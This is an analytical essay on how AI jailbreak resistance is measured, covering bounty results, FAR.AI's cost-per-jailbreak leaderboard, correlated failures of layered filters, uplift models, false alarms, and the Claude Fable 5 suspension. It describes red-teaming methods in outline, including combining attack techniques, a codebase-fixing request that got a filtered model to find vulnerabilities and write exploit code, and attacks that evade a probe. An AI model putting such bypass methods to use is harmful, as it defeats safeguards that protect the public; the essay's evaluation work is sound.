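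Definitions matter even more when comparing different organisations' results. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. That is more than 5,000 times the rate for Anthropic's final system. Much of the gap must come from what each organisation counted, since Gray Swan counted individual breaks and Anthropic counted only methods that worked on at least six questions. Comparisons within the contest are more meaningful because all the models faced the same pool of attackers. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

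### Hours to a break

Query counts are hard to relate to a real attacker, who could send a thousand careless queries or spend a week on ten good ones. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports how long the UK AI Security Institute took to find universal jailbreaks in an earlier generation of models. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although the institute still broke every system. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. The rise probably reflects better safeguards, because one institute did all the testing and its attackers were presumably improving too.

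Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. He attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards. The most capable model available to a buyer may therefore not be the best protected.

The time taken to find weaknesses in a bounty programme is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's tests, four methods got all eight questions past the earlier pair of classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by the finders' own estimates. Only one such method was found for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Serious weaknesses in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30 hours. The two-stage system therefore looks weaker than the exchange classifier on hours, although the two have the same number of weaknesses per thousand queries.

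Cunningham and colleagues note that the final system had the longest minimum time to find a weakness of the four. That isn't strong evidence, because the minimum tends to be shorter when there are more weaknesses to find. If people find only one, the minimum is the time that discovery took, while a system with 13 weaknesses has 13 chances for a quick discovery.

Averages like these also include only the people who succeeded. A fairer figure divides everyone's hours by the number of breaks. For the final system, attackers found one serious weakness in 1,736 hours, which is compatible with any true average above about 310 hours. No method worked on all eight questions, so by the rule of three, the result supports an average of more than about 580 hours (1,736 / 3) for attackers like these to find one that does. That is 14 or 15 working weeks for one person, or a week and a half for a team of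 ten. Whether that is long enough depends on who would put in the time and how much harm they could then do.

The calculation assumes that the hundredth hour of trying is no more productive than the first, but people learn as they go. The hours are also approximate, because Anthropic estimated them from server logs in five-minute blocks. The 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours average nearly two a minute, so many probably came from scripts or were quick variations on earlier ones.

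### Dollars to a break

FAR.AI instead tried to put a price on a jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested flagship models from four companies in July 2026:

1. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. This allows more than 100 million different attacks.
2. The software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked another 500.
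3. They tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.
4. Combinations that worked on at least half of a domain's requests went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the domain's full set of 72.
5. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

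| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by the expert | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and picks combinations at random. Against Grok, 6% of the random combinations worked but 77% of the expert's did, so a skilled attacker would need only one or two tries to find one that works. Random search was still a good guide to which domains each model was weak in. Across the five domains for Grok and Gemini, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A tester without an expert could use random search to find the weak domains, but would badly underestimate how weak they are.

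The dollar figures are less solid than the counts. For Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI divided what it had spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its announcement, gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, which seems to come from the same method. The technical report also has a more careful model of an attacker who needs just one jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works

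This attacker tests each combination on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. It tests each remaining combination 103 times in total, enough to be fairly confident of a success rate of 75%. The model also adjusts for near-duplicates, since versions of the same trick exploit the same weakness. By this method, a jailbreak for Grok's cyber domain costs $206 instead of $24.

The $14,000 bound also comes from the model. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the rule of three supports "fewer than 3 in 1,000", so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. It is less clear how 333 combinations come to $14,000. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every domain without a universal jailbreak, even though the models have different prices. They also give the same figure for an attacker who skips the first check and runs all 103 tests on every combination, although that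 check reduces the estimated cost in Grok's chemical domain from $719 to $102. If $14,200 is right without the check, the bound for an attacker who uses it and drops nearly every combination after 8 tests should be only about $1,100.

FAR.AI reports that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. That ratio is between a simple average for Grok and a modelled bound for Fable 5, so the real one could be much smaller. The ranking is more reliable, because it never changed when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions of their cost model one at a time. Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, and no universal jailbreak was found for the other two models.

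The biology results also need caution. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but FAR.AI's automated graders missed a third of the successful biology answers in a hand-checked sample. If they missed that many on every attack, a method that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% cut-off. The graders can't miss that many on every attack, because they found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the biology results may overstate how well Grok 4.5 and Gemini resist attack.

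The leaderboard doesn't measure false alarms, so a product that blocked every chemistry question would do as well as Fable 5. This matters for Fable 5 because it still had its large safety margin in July. FAR.AI also ran the test before Anthropic retrained the biology filter, so Fable 5's result is out of date. The July edition predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as new models come out.

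### A floor and not a certificate

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 lists common types of attack and ways to combine them, and requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor because passing shows only that a model resisted a sample of known attacks, and many others exist. A model that fails is open to attacks that other companies already block in their own products, so its developer can hardly argue that the problem is unsolved.

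The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query the model and adjust to its replies. Timm and colleagues left them out because running such a search for every combination would cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. The test is therefore least informative about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says explicitly that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

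Gleave has worked on this kind of robustness for a decade and was until recently pessimistic about stopping determined misusers. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he is now relatively optimistic, partly because developers can monitor a model's reasoning and internal states, and partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's current safeguards have performed well on weapons risks. His optimism is about several layers of safeguards working together, so it doesn't show that any single filter would hold up alone.

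Version 1.0 is still too loose to certify against, because two testers could disagree about what counts as "reasonable" or "easily discovered". FAR.AI's own procedure could provide the missing numbers, such as 1,500 combinations and a 75% cut-off. Developers could then train against the published techniques, which would be fine for a minimum standard as long as FAR.AI keeps adding new ones.

### What "no break found" supports

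A test that finds no break is only as informative as the attacks it tried. For example, FAR.AI found no break in 1,000 random combinations. This supports the claim that fewer than 0.3% of combinations work in a given domain, but with 100 million possible combinations, nearly 300,000 could still work. FAR.AI also found no break in 500 combinations selected by an expert, which is stronger evidence because that selection succeeded so often against Grok and Gemini.

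Skill can matter more than the number of attempts. In Anthropic's bounty programme, people sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage system and found no method that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same version, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. For the final system, the paper reports only the bounty-style test, so its clean result could also miss jailbreaks that experts would find. Only 26% of participants in Gray Swan's open November contest broke anything, which suggests that most people in such contests may contribute little.

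The access testers are given can make a test tougher or easier on a system than a real attack would be. Anthropic's red-teamers had the questions, practice checklists and permission to keep trying, whereas a real attacker who sends thousands of requests about nerve agents may lose the account or be noticed by security staff. But a test on a special copy of the system can miss faults in the public one. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, and that even a perfect classifier is useless if it is set up wrongly. At least part of the testing should therefore use the product exactly as customers get it.

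The reward limits how long people will keep trying. If a skilled red-teamer values an hour at $100, a $35,000 bounty justifies at most 350 hours of work, and fewer if success is uncertain. Such a bounty provides little evidence about attacks that would take 1,000 hours, which a government or a well-funded criminal group could fund. Larger prizes justify longer attempts. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. The rules for dividing the money also affect what a bounty tests. Anthropic cut its rewards for methods that worked on only a few questions and raised them for universal ones, so its results are better evidence about universal jailbreaks than about narrow ones, which are enough for an attacker who wants the answer to one particular question.

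Testers may also be unable to publish what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe confidentiality agreements that prevent researchers from disclosing jailbreaks publicly. They add that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, which may discourage reporting. The absence of a published jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that nobody has found one.

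## What a failed filter costs compared with a failed base model

When an attacker gets past one safeguard, the damage depends on whether another one stops the attack. If the base model can refuse and the filter can block, every harmful request ends in one of four ways:

| | Filter catches it | Filter misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model refuses | No harm, and either layer would have been enough | No harm, because the model refused |
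| Base model complies | No harm, because the filter blocked the answer | The attacker gets an answer |

Only the bottom-right case can do harm, and even then the answer may be useless.

Suppose the model complies with 20% of attacks and the filter independently misses 2%. Then 20% × 2% = 0.4% of attacks get through. If the filter stops working, 20% get through, which is 50 times as many as before. If the model loses its refusals instead, perhaps because someone finds a jailbreak that always works on it, 2% get through, which is five times as many as before.

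Losing the layer that misses fewer attacks generally does more harm than losing the other. Here, that layer is the filter. It would be the model if the model complied with only 1% of attacks and the filter missed 30%.

The 0.4% estimate assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. If the filter misses 30% of the attacks that fool the model, then 20% × 30% = 6% get through, 15 times the estimate. The filter's 2% miss rate could still be correct for a different set of requests, such as plainly worded harmful ones. It can't apply to this same set of attacks, because the share that gets past both layers can't exceed the share that gets past the filter. If the filter missed only 2% of the whole set, at most 2% could get through, which is still five times the estimate.

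A standard therefore has to test the filter on attacks that defeat the base model. The tester attacks the model with the filter switched off, keeps the attacks that work and runs the filter on those. To test an output filter, the tester also needs the harmful answers that the attacks produced.

### Whether the layers fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that face the same attacks. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

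share that gets past both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the model's and filter's failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the share of attacks that get through is the product of their failure rates, as people assume when they recommend several layers. For a correlated example, suppose the model complies with 20% of attacks, and the filter misses 30% of those and 1% of the rest, or 6.8% overall. Multiplying the two failure rates would predict that 1.4% of attacks get through, but 6% do, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46. The model's refusals add very little protection in this example, since only 6.8% would get through without them.

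Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older open models. In one run, a program searched for 100 prompts that would get harmful answers from the model Vicuna-7B with no safeguards in place, and 76 of them worked. The researchers then tried the same prompts with each safeguard added:

| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests blocked | Successful attacks, of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
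| None | – | 76 |
| Probe on the model's middle layer | 89% | 75 |
| Guard model | 98% | 1 |

The probe looks somewhat worse than the guard model on plain requests, but it is nearly useless on attacks that fool the base model, even though this search never targeted the probe. The attacks moved its scores into the range it gave to harmless prompts. This shows that a test on plain requests can be badly misleading. It doesn't show that probes fail in general, because this one was simple and Anthropic's best probe did far better on past attacks.

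A search aimed directly at the guard model succeeded 3% of the time. An attack in which a language model rewrote its own prompts succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Testers therefore need to use several attack methods, because a filter that stops one kind of attack may be much worse at stopping another.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different filters for AI agents miss the same actions. These filters check each action before it runs. Of 1,119 actions, 560 were ones that a filter should block, such as deleting a live database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 59 of the 560 (10.5%). If their errors were independent, about 6 of these misses would have been shared, but 29 were. A set of hand-written rules missed 75, and one of the judges also missed 7 of those, close to the 8 expected if their errors were independent.

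Yang converts these results into an effective number of layers:

*n* = ln(share missed by both) / ln(geometric mean of the two miss rates)

The two judges together amount to about 1.3 layers (ln(0.052) / ln(0.105)), while the rules and a judge amount to about 2.1. Using judges from different companies barely helped. Yang cautions that the data don't establish that the rules are independent, and no attacker was trying to evade them. The rules missed 53% on a set of cloud and identity tasks they weren't written for.

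Neither judge was a base model deciding whether to refuse. But base models and guard models are both language models, so I expect their errors to overlap more with each other than with the errors of fixed rules. The guard model stopped 75 of the 76 attacks that got past the base model, which is evidence against this, at least for an attacker who ignores the filter. Developers have to measure the overlap for their own base model and guard model.

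### From a bypass to actual harm

A pass rate doesn't measure harm, since an attacker who gets one answer may need a hundred more. Clymer and colleagues try to bridge this gap with their uplift model, which combines three things:

- The time-cost curve gives the chance that someone succeeds at a harmful project after spending a certain amount of time on it. There is one curve for people without AI and another for people with an unprotected AI.
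- The "willingness to pay" distribution describes how much time people will spend before they give up.
- The evasion cost is the extra time needed to get a given number of harmful requests past the safeguards. Red-teamers provide this estimate.

If people make *a* attempts a year, each success does damage *D*, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of time spent, the expected damage per year is

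*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The uplift of a protected AI is its *R* minus the *R* without AI. (The printed formula for the risk without AI uses the success curve for an unprotected AI. This must be a slip, because safeguards that slowed anyone down would then always give a negative uplift. The definitions require the no-AI curve.)

To get the curve for a protected AI, the model shifts the unprotected one. If someone makes *Q* harmful requests per unit of time, *r* requests normally take *r*/*Q*. With safeguards they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the evasion cost, and the person ends up with the same chance of success as before:

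*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose one hundred people a year attempt something terrible, and each makes one request every two days when using an unprotected AI. With one set of safeguards, getting each request through takes four extra days, so a month's work takes three months. With another, an attacker spends a month finding a universal jailbreak and then works as fast as with the unprotected AI.

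| People give up after | People per year | Success with no AI | Unprotected AI | Four extra days per request | One month for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 12 months | 5 | 2% | 20% | 6% | 19% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.125 | 2.95 | 0.55 | 1.70 |
| Uplift (successes per year) | | | 2.825 | 0.425 | 1.575 |

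In the first protected version, for example, the expected number of successes is 25 × 1% + 5 × 6% = 0.55. Subtracting the 0.125 that would happen anyway leaves an uplift of 0.425. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the added damage would be $425 million a year, compared with about $1.6 billion for the version with a universal jailbreak. A developer with a $500 million limit could release only the first version.

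Both versions stop the people who give up after a month. The difference comes mainly from the most persistent people, who lose eight months of their year to the first set of safeguards but only one month to the second. This is a good reason for tests to focus on universal jailbreaks. It also means a filter can be worth having even if a determined person can beat it, as long as beating it takes enough of their time.

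The same model can estimate the effect of losing either layer. A red team would measure the evasion cost with both layers working, with the filter off, and with the filter on but in front of a model trained to comply with every request. Each result would give a different uplift.

Some safeguards are hard to combine in one test. Red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues suggest telling them when the system would have banned them and adding the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped write the paper, presents this in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, as a practical answer to the difficulty of testing all the safeguards at once.

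As written, the model can give a negative uplift even with the correct curve. If evasion takes long enough, the protected curve falls below the no-AI curve, but in reality anyone delayed that much would stop using the AI. A developer using the model should take the higher of the two curves at each point.

### How long a developer has to respond

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that makes every safeguard useless overnight. The risk rose quickly and eventually levelled off. With the example settings, it still took three months to cross the developer's limit, because people needed time to complete their attempts at misuse. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would therefore have acted in time.

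The three-month estimate depends on the model's settings, and some of the assumptions behind them are doubtful. The most important is probably that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak could attract people who would never have tried otherwise, and expected damage is proportional to the number of attempts. The main model also assumes that a fixed number of people try each year, so it leaves out anyone a capable AI encourages to start.

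The next most important assumption is that harm takes time. The model covers novices with less than $30,000, who need at least two weeks to succeed. If a universal jailbreak let someone do serious damage within days, a month would be much too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open problem, and some cyberattacks could be among them. The model would also be a poor fit for a skilled group that lacks only one step.

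Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. I would trust the model to compare two sets of safeguards, but I would not base a release decision on its damage estimate.

### Repairs, shared filters and gaps in coverage

Filters are usually quicker to repair than base models. After the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5, for example, Anthropic had a retrained cyber filter ready in about two weeks. A developer can also lower a filter's threshold while working on a better fix. Changing a base model's refusals is riskier because the training can affect everything else the model does, so the developer has more to retest.

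Quick repairs have drawbacks. Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some bypasses may have no quick repair. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks allows a higher rating for those that exploit a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch.

A filter failure also spreads to every product that shares the filter, but the products share a base model too, so this isn't much of a reason to treat filters differently. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5 through its own apps and three large cloud companies, and according to its help page, automatic model switching works the same way wherever Claude is available. A bypass found in one place would probably work in the others, and so would a fix.

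A filter's failure matters more for guard models that companies download, such as Llama Guard. One such model may protect many unrelated base models. Attackers can practise on their own copy without anyone noticing, and a fix helps only the companies that install it.

A filter also covers only certain harms. Anthropic's cyber filter leaves out fraud and scams that don't involve malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, and bypassing CAPTCHAs. Separate filters cover some of the excluded topics, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. If no filter covers a harm, only the base model's refusals can block it in real time. In the first example, 20% of attacks would get through instead of 0.4%. Base models therefore need broad testing, however good the filters are.

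Downloadable base models are a different problem, because anyone who runs one can simply leave the filter off. The model's refusals are not much safer, since further training can remove them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes this in a formula for expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

It then multiplies the AI's contribution by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model available to the public through an API, lower for one restricted to trusted customers, and possibly above 1 for a downloadable model, because people can copy it, retrain it and remove its safety layers. A filter test is still useful to an honest company that runs a downloadable model for its customers, but it should not count as evidence that the download is safe. The developer also can't recall the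 copies if a serious problem turns up.

Timm and colleagues add that a terrorist stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that will help. A better filter on one product will therefore prevent less harm if equally capable products have worse filters. The uplift model can account for this by including those other products in the no-AI curve, which would then represent the world without this particular AI.

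### The cost of false alarms

Adding a filter to a model reduces misses but increases false alarms, because a harmful request gets through only if both layers fail, while either layer can stop a harmless one. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and the filter independently blocks 3%, the two together stop about 4.9% of harmless requests.

Combined safeguards can refuse more harmless prompts than separate tests of each one suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one. When they tested the seven safeguards separately, at least one of them led to a refusal on 60 prompts. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that were not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change what the base model reads or how the system produces its answer, and this apparently led to the new refusals. On a second set of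 400 harmless prompts, the assembled system refused 398 (99.5%). Both sets are much harder than normal traffic, but a refusal rate that high on any harmless set is clearly a failure.

Fable 5 is an example of how a filter's false alarms affect users. At its launch, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the filter would block some harmless requests at first. It blocked almost all harmless biology requests. Anthropic said in August that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Releasing the model early let programmers and writers use it sooner, but biologists mostly got a weaker model.

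This seems a reasonable choice for a short period, especially since a flagged request still gets an answer from the weaker model. The difference may be small for someone who wants help with a lab result, but it is much larger for a scientist developing a drug, who may need the abilities that the weaker model lacks. Even after the August update, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

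In cybersecurity, false alarms can make people less safe. Anthropic deliberately blocks penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it can better ensure that only people it trusts have access. The company argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people find and responsibly disclose software flaws. If that is right, each time the filter stops a defender, a flaw may stay open for longer.

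One way to set the threshold is to express the cost of both kinds of error in dollars. Suppose a lower threshold would stop one more harmful request but also block 10,000 more harmless ones, each costing its user $5 in lost time, for a total of $50,000. If a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage, the lower threshold is worth it when answering the harmful request would have raised the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 20,000. It seems plausible that answering a detailed question about making a pathogen more contagious would raise the chance that much, but helping someone scan a public website almost certainly wouldn't. This crude calculation shows why one threshold shouldn't apply to every type of harm.

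Developers can also block fewer legitimate requests by checking who the user is. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic now gives life science professionals access to some of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. A tester would have to treat this as a separate configuration, since the filter for verified users will allow some requests that the public filter blocks.

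### A stricter standard for filters, or one test for the whole system

There is a good case for holding filters to a stricter standard than base models. Developers now release some models only because of their filters, so a failed filter gives the public abilities that the developer judged too dangerous to release. In Anthropic's systems, the robustness of the whole system also seems to depend mainly on the filter's robustness. Cunningham and colleagues cited earlier company research that found this to defend comparing filters on two different base models. A filter also has a much narrower job than a base model and is easier to repair, so it's fair to expect more of it.

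But this doesn't justify one strict number for all filters. What a filter has to achieve depends on the model behind it:

required miss rate = highest acceptable pass rate / share of attacks that fool the model

If a developer can accept 0.4% of attacks getting through, a model that complies with 20% of attacks needs a filter that misses no more than 2% of the attacks that fool the model. A model that complies with nearly everything, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did under FAR.AI's attacks, needs a filter that misses no more than about 0.4%. A model that complies with 1% could use a filter that misses 40%. Requiring a 0.4% miss rate for all three would cause extra false alarms for users of the third model, with little benefit.

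The opposing view is that a standard should test only the finished system, because attackers and customers never interact with a filter on its own, and testing parts separately can poorly predict how the whole performs. Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model and tested the other six safeguards one at a time. From those results, they estimated that 47% of harmful requests would succeed against all six together. When they attacked the combined six, 57% succeeded. This was only slightly better than the best single safeguard, against which 65% succeeded.

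Yang found a similar problem with accuracy scores. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, which would look like progress on any test of the rules alone. But the new rules caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had missed. A standard that rewarded this improvement would encourage developers to spend money on filters without making anyone safer.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports results for finished systems. Averaged over all the systems tested, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on ordinary harmful requests to 18.65% under attack. A buyer can use figures like these directly, but an engineer can't tell from them whether the filter or the base model needs work.

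The benchmark's developers also expect companies to train their systems to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, whatever the request is about, and may test such refusals separately in future. A system that recognises only the format of a jailbreak would do well on a fixed set of attacks but badly on a new set, and it might also refuse harmless requests written in the same format.

I think whole-system tests are necessary but not enough. Companies sell guard models separately, so these models need testing before anyone builds a system around them. A whole-system result also no longer applies once the developer replaces the filter or the base model, while a separate filter test can show whether a new base model has made the filter worse.

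The third reason is statistical. By the rule of three, a tester who wants to show that fewer than 0.5% of attacks get through must run 600 attacks on the whole system without a single success. If the model is known to comply with 20% of attacks, the tester can instead show that the filter misses less than 2.5% of those, which requires the filter to block only 120 of them without a miss. Finding those 120 takes about 600 attempts with the filter off, but the tester can reuse them on each new version of the filter, as long as the base model stays the same and the developer hasn't trained on them.

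A sensible standard would attack the whole system to decide whether a product passes, and would also test the filter on attacks that already defeat the base model. For most harms, the filter's maximum miss rate could depend on how often the base model complies. For the worst harms, such as help with biological weapons, the tester should assume that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that always works on the base model. The filter would then have to meet the whole system's limit by itself, which justifies a stricter standard for filters for these harms.

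Both parts of the filter test need the developer's help. An outsider can't switch off the filter on a commercial product, and only the developer can supply a version of the model that complies with everything. That version would be about as dangerous as the unprotected product, so the developer would have to keep it under tight security and let testers use it without giving them a copy.

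## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and scales for grading a bypass

In June 2026, the US government restricted a commercial model because of a filter bypass that the model's developer considered minor. The two had no common scale for grading the bypass's severity. Several organisations have since proposed such scales, and the June dispute is a useful test of them.

### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. In the month before, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic called the filters "stricter than would be ideal" and promised to reduce false alarms later.

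Government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), cites the model's own documentation as showing that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both accounts could be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal.

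According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filter should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

US officials learned of the report, and at 5:21pm Eastern time on June 12 Anthropic received an export control directive. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. CNAS writes that the government had never before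 used these powers to restrict an AI model.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days offline. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". SecureBio notes that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

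### What the two sides said

The administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. CyberScoop describes Amazon's document as a threat intelligence report that alarmed officials. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so Fable could return to general release, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

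The accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to act first. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), a blog post, cites a Tom's Hardware headline in which Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix the bypass before the controls. CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The accounts also differ on the number of bypasses. CNAS mentions reports from Amazon and several other companies, while Anthropic understood that the government had received one.

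Anthropic's account became less favourable to the company over time. On June 12, Anthropic said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and didn't mention exploit code. It disclosed the exploit on June 30.

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names as having tried the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and didn't publish the prompts or the number of attempts.

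If the results are right, Amazon's examples were harmless, but the technique itself may still have been harmful, because the researchers may have stopped once they had made their point. To find out what else the technique could do, a tester would have to try it on tasks that Fable 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but doesn't describe a test of this kind.

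The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* gives the best argument for the government's side. Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release. If people could easily bypass the safeguards, the public version would pose the same risk. A government might well intervene over a risk that large in another technology. The argument depends on whether the bypass gave access to the dangerous abilities, and the public evidence suggests it didn't.

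Anthropic objected that no developer could meet the standard the government had applied. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. The treatment of GPT-5.5 partly supports this objection. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for that model within six hours, and the US government imposed no export controls. But Fable 5 was the more capable model, so officials had some reason to be stricter with it.

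### The repaired filter

Anthropic's retrained cyber filter blocks over 99% of attempts that use the reported technique, but that figure doesn't measure how well the filter handles new variations. Anthropic also gave no figure for the increase in false alarms.

A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit unless its own filters stop it. If Anthropic is right that the reported behaviour was harmless, the new filter mostly burdened programmers in order to settle a dispute.

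Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so highly of the old ones, it is harder to see why the department needed to take the model offline. But the source for CAISI's opinion is Anthropic, the company whose safeguards it tested. The Center for AI Safety reports that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, overstates CAISI's role by saying that it verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post claims only the general endorsement.

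### The safety margin

Anthropic describes the Amazon bypass as an intrusion into its safety margin, the range of requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably harmless. For example, a filter might score requests from 0 to 100, with real danger starting at 70. If the threshold is also 70, a disguise that lowers every score by 20 points lets through requests that should score as high as 89, including very dangerous ones. If the threshold is 40, the same disguise lets through only requests that should score below 60, none of which are dangerous. An attacker would need a disguise that lowers scores by more than 30 points to get anything harmful through. However, the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 69.

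A bypass into the margin is therefore more a warning than a breach, because it shows that someone has found a disguise that works a little and that someone else may improve. The margin is much less useful against a disguise that makes a dangerous request look completely harmless, as the attacks on Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe did.

A standard that only counted bypasses would penalise developers for having a margin. A filter with its threshold at 70 has no margin, so nobody can bypass it to reach harmless content. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40, red teams will probably report more bypasses, even though the product is safer. Testers need to record both the number of bypasses and what each one reached.

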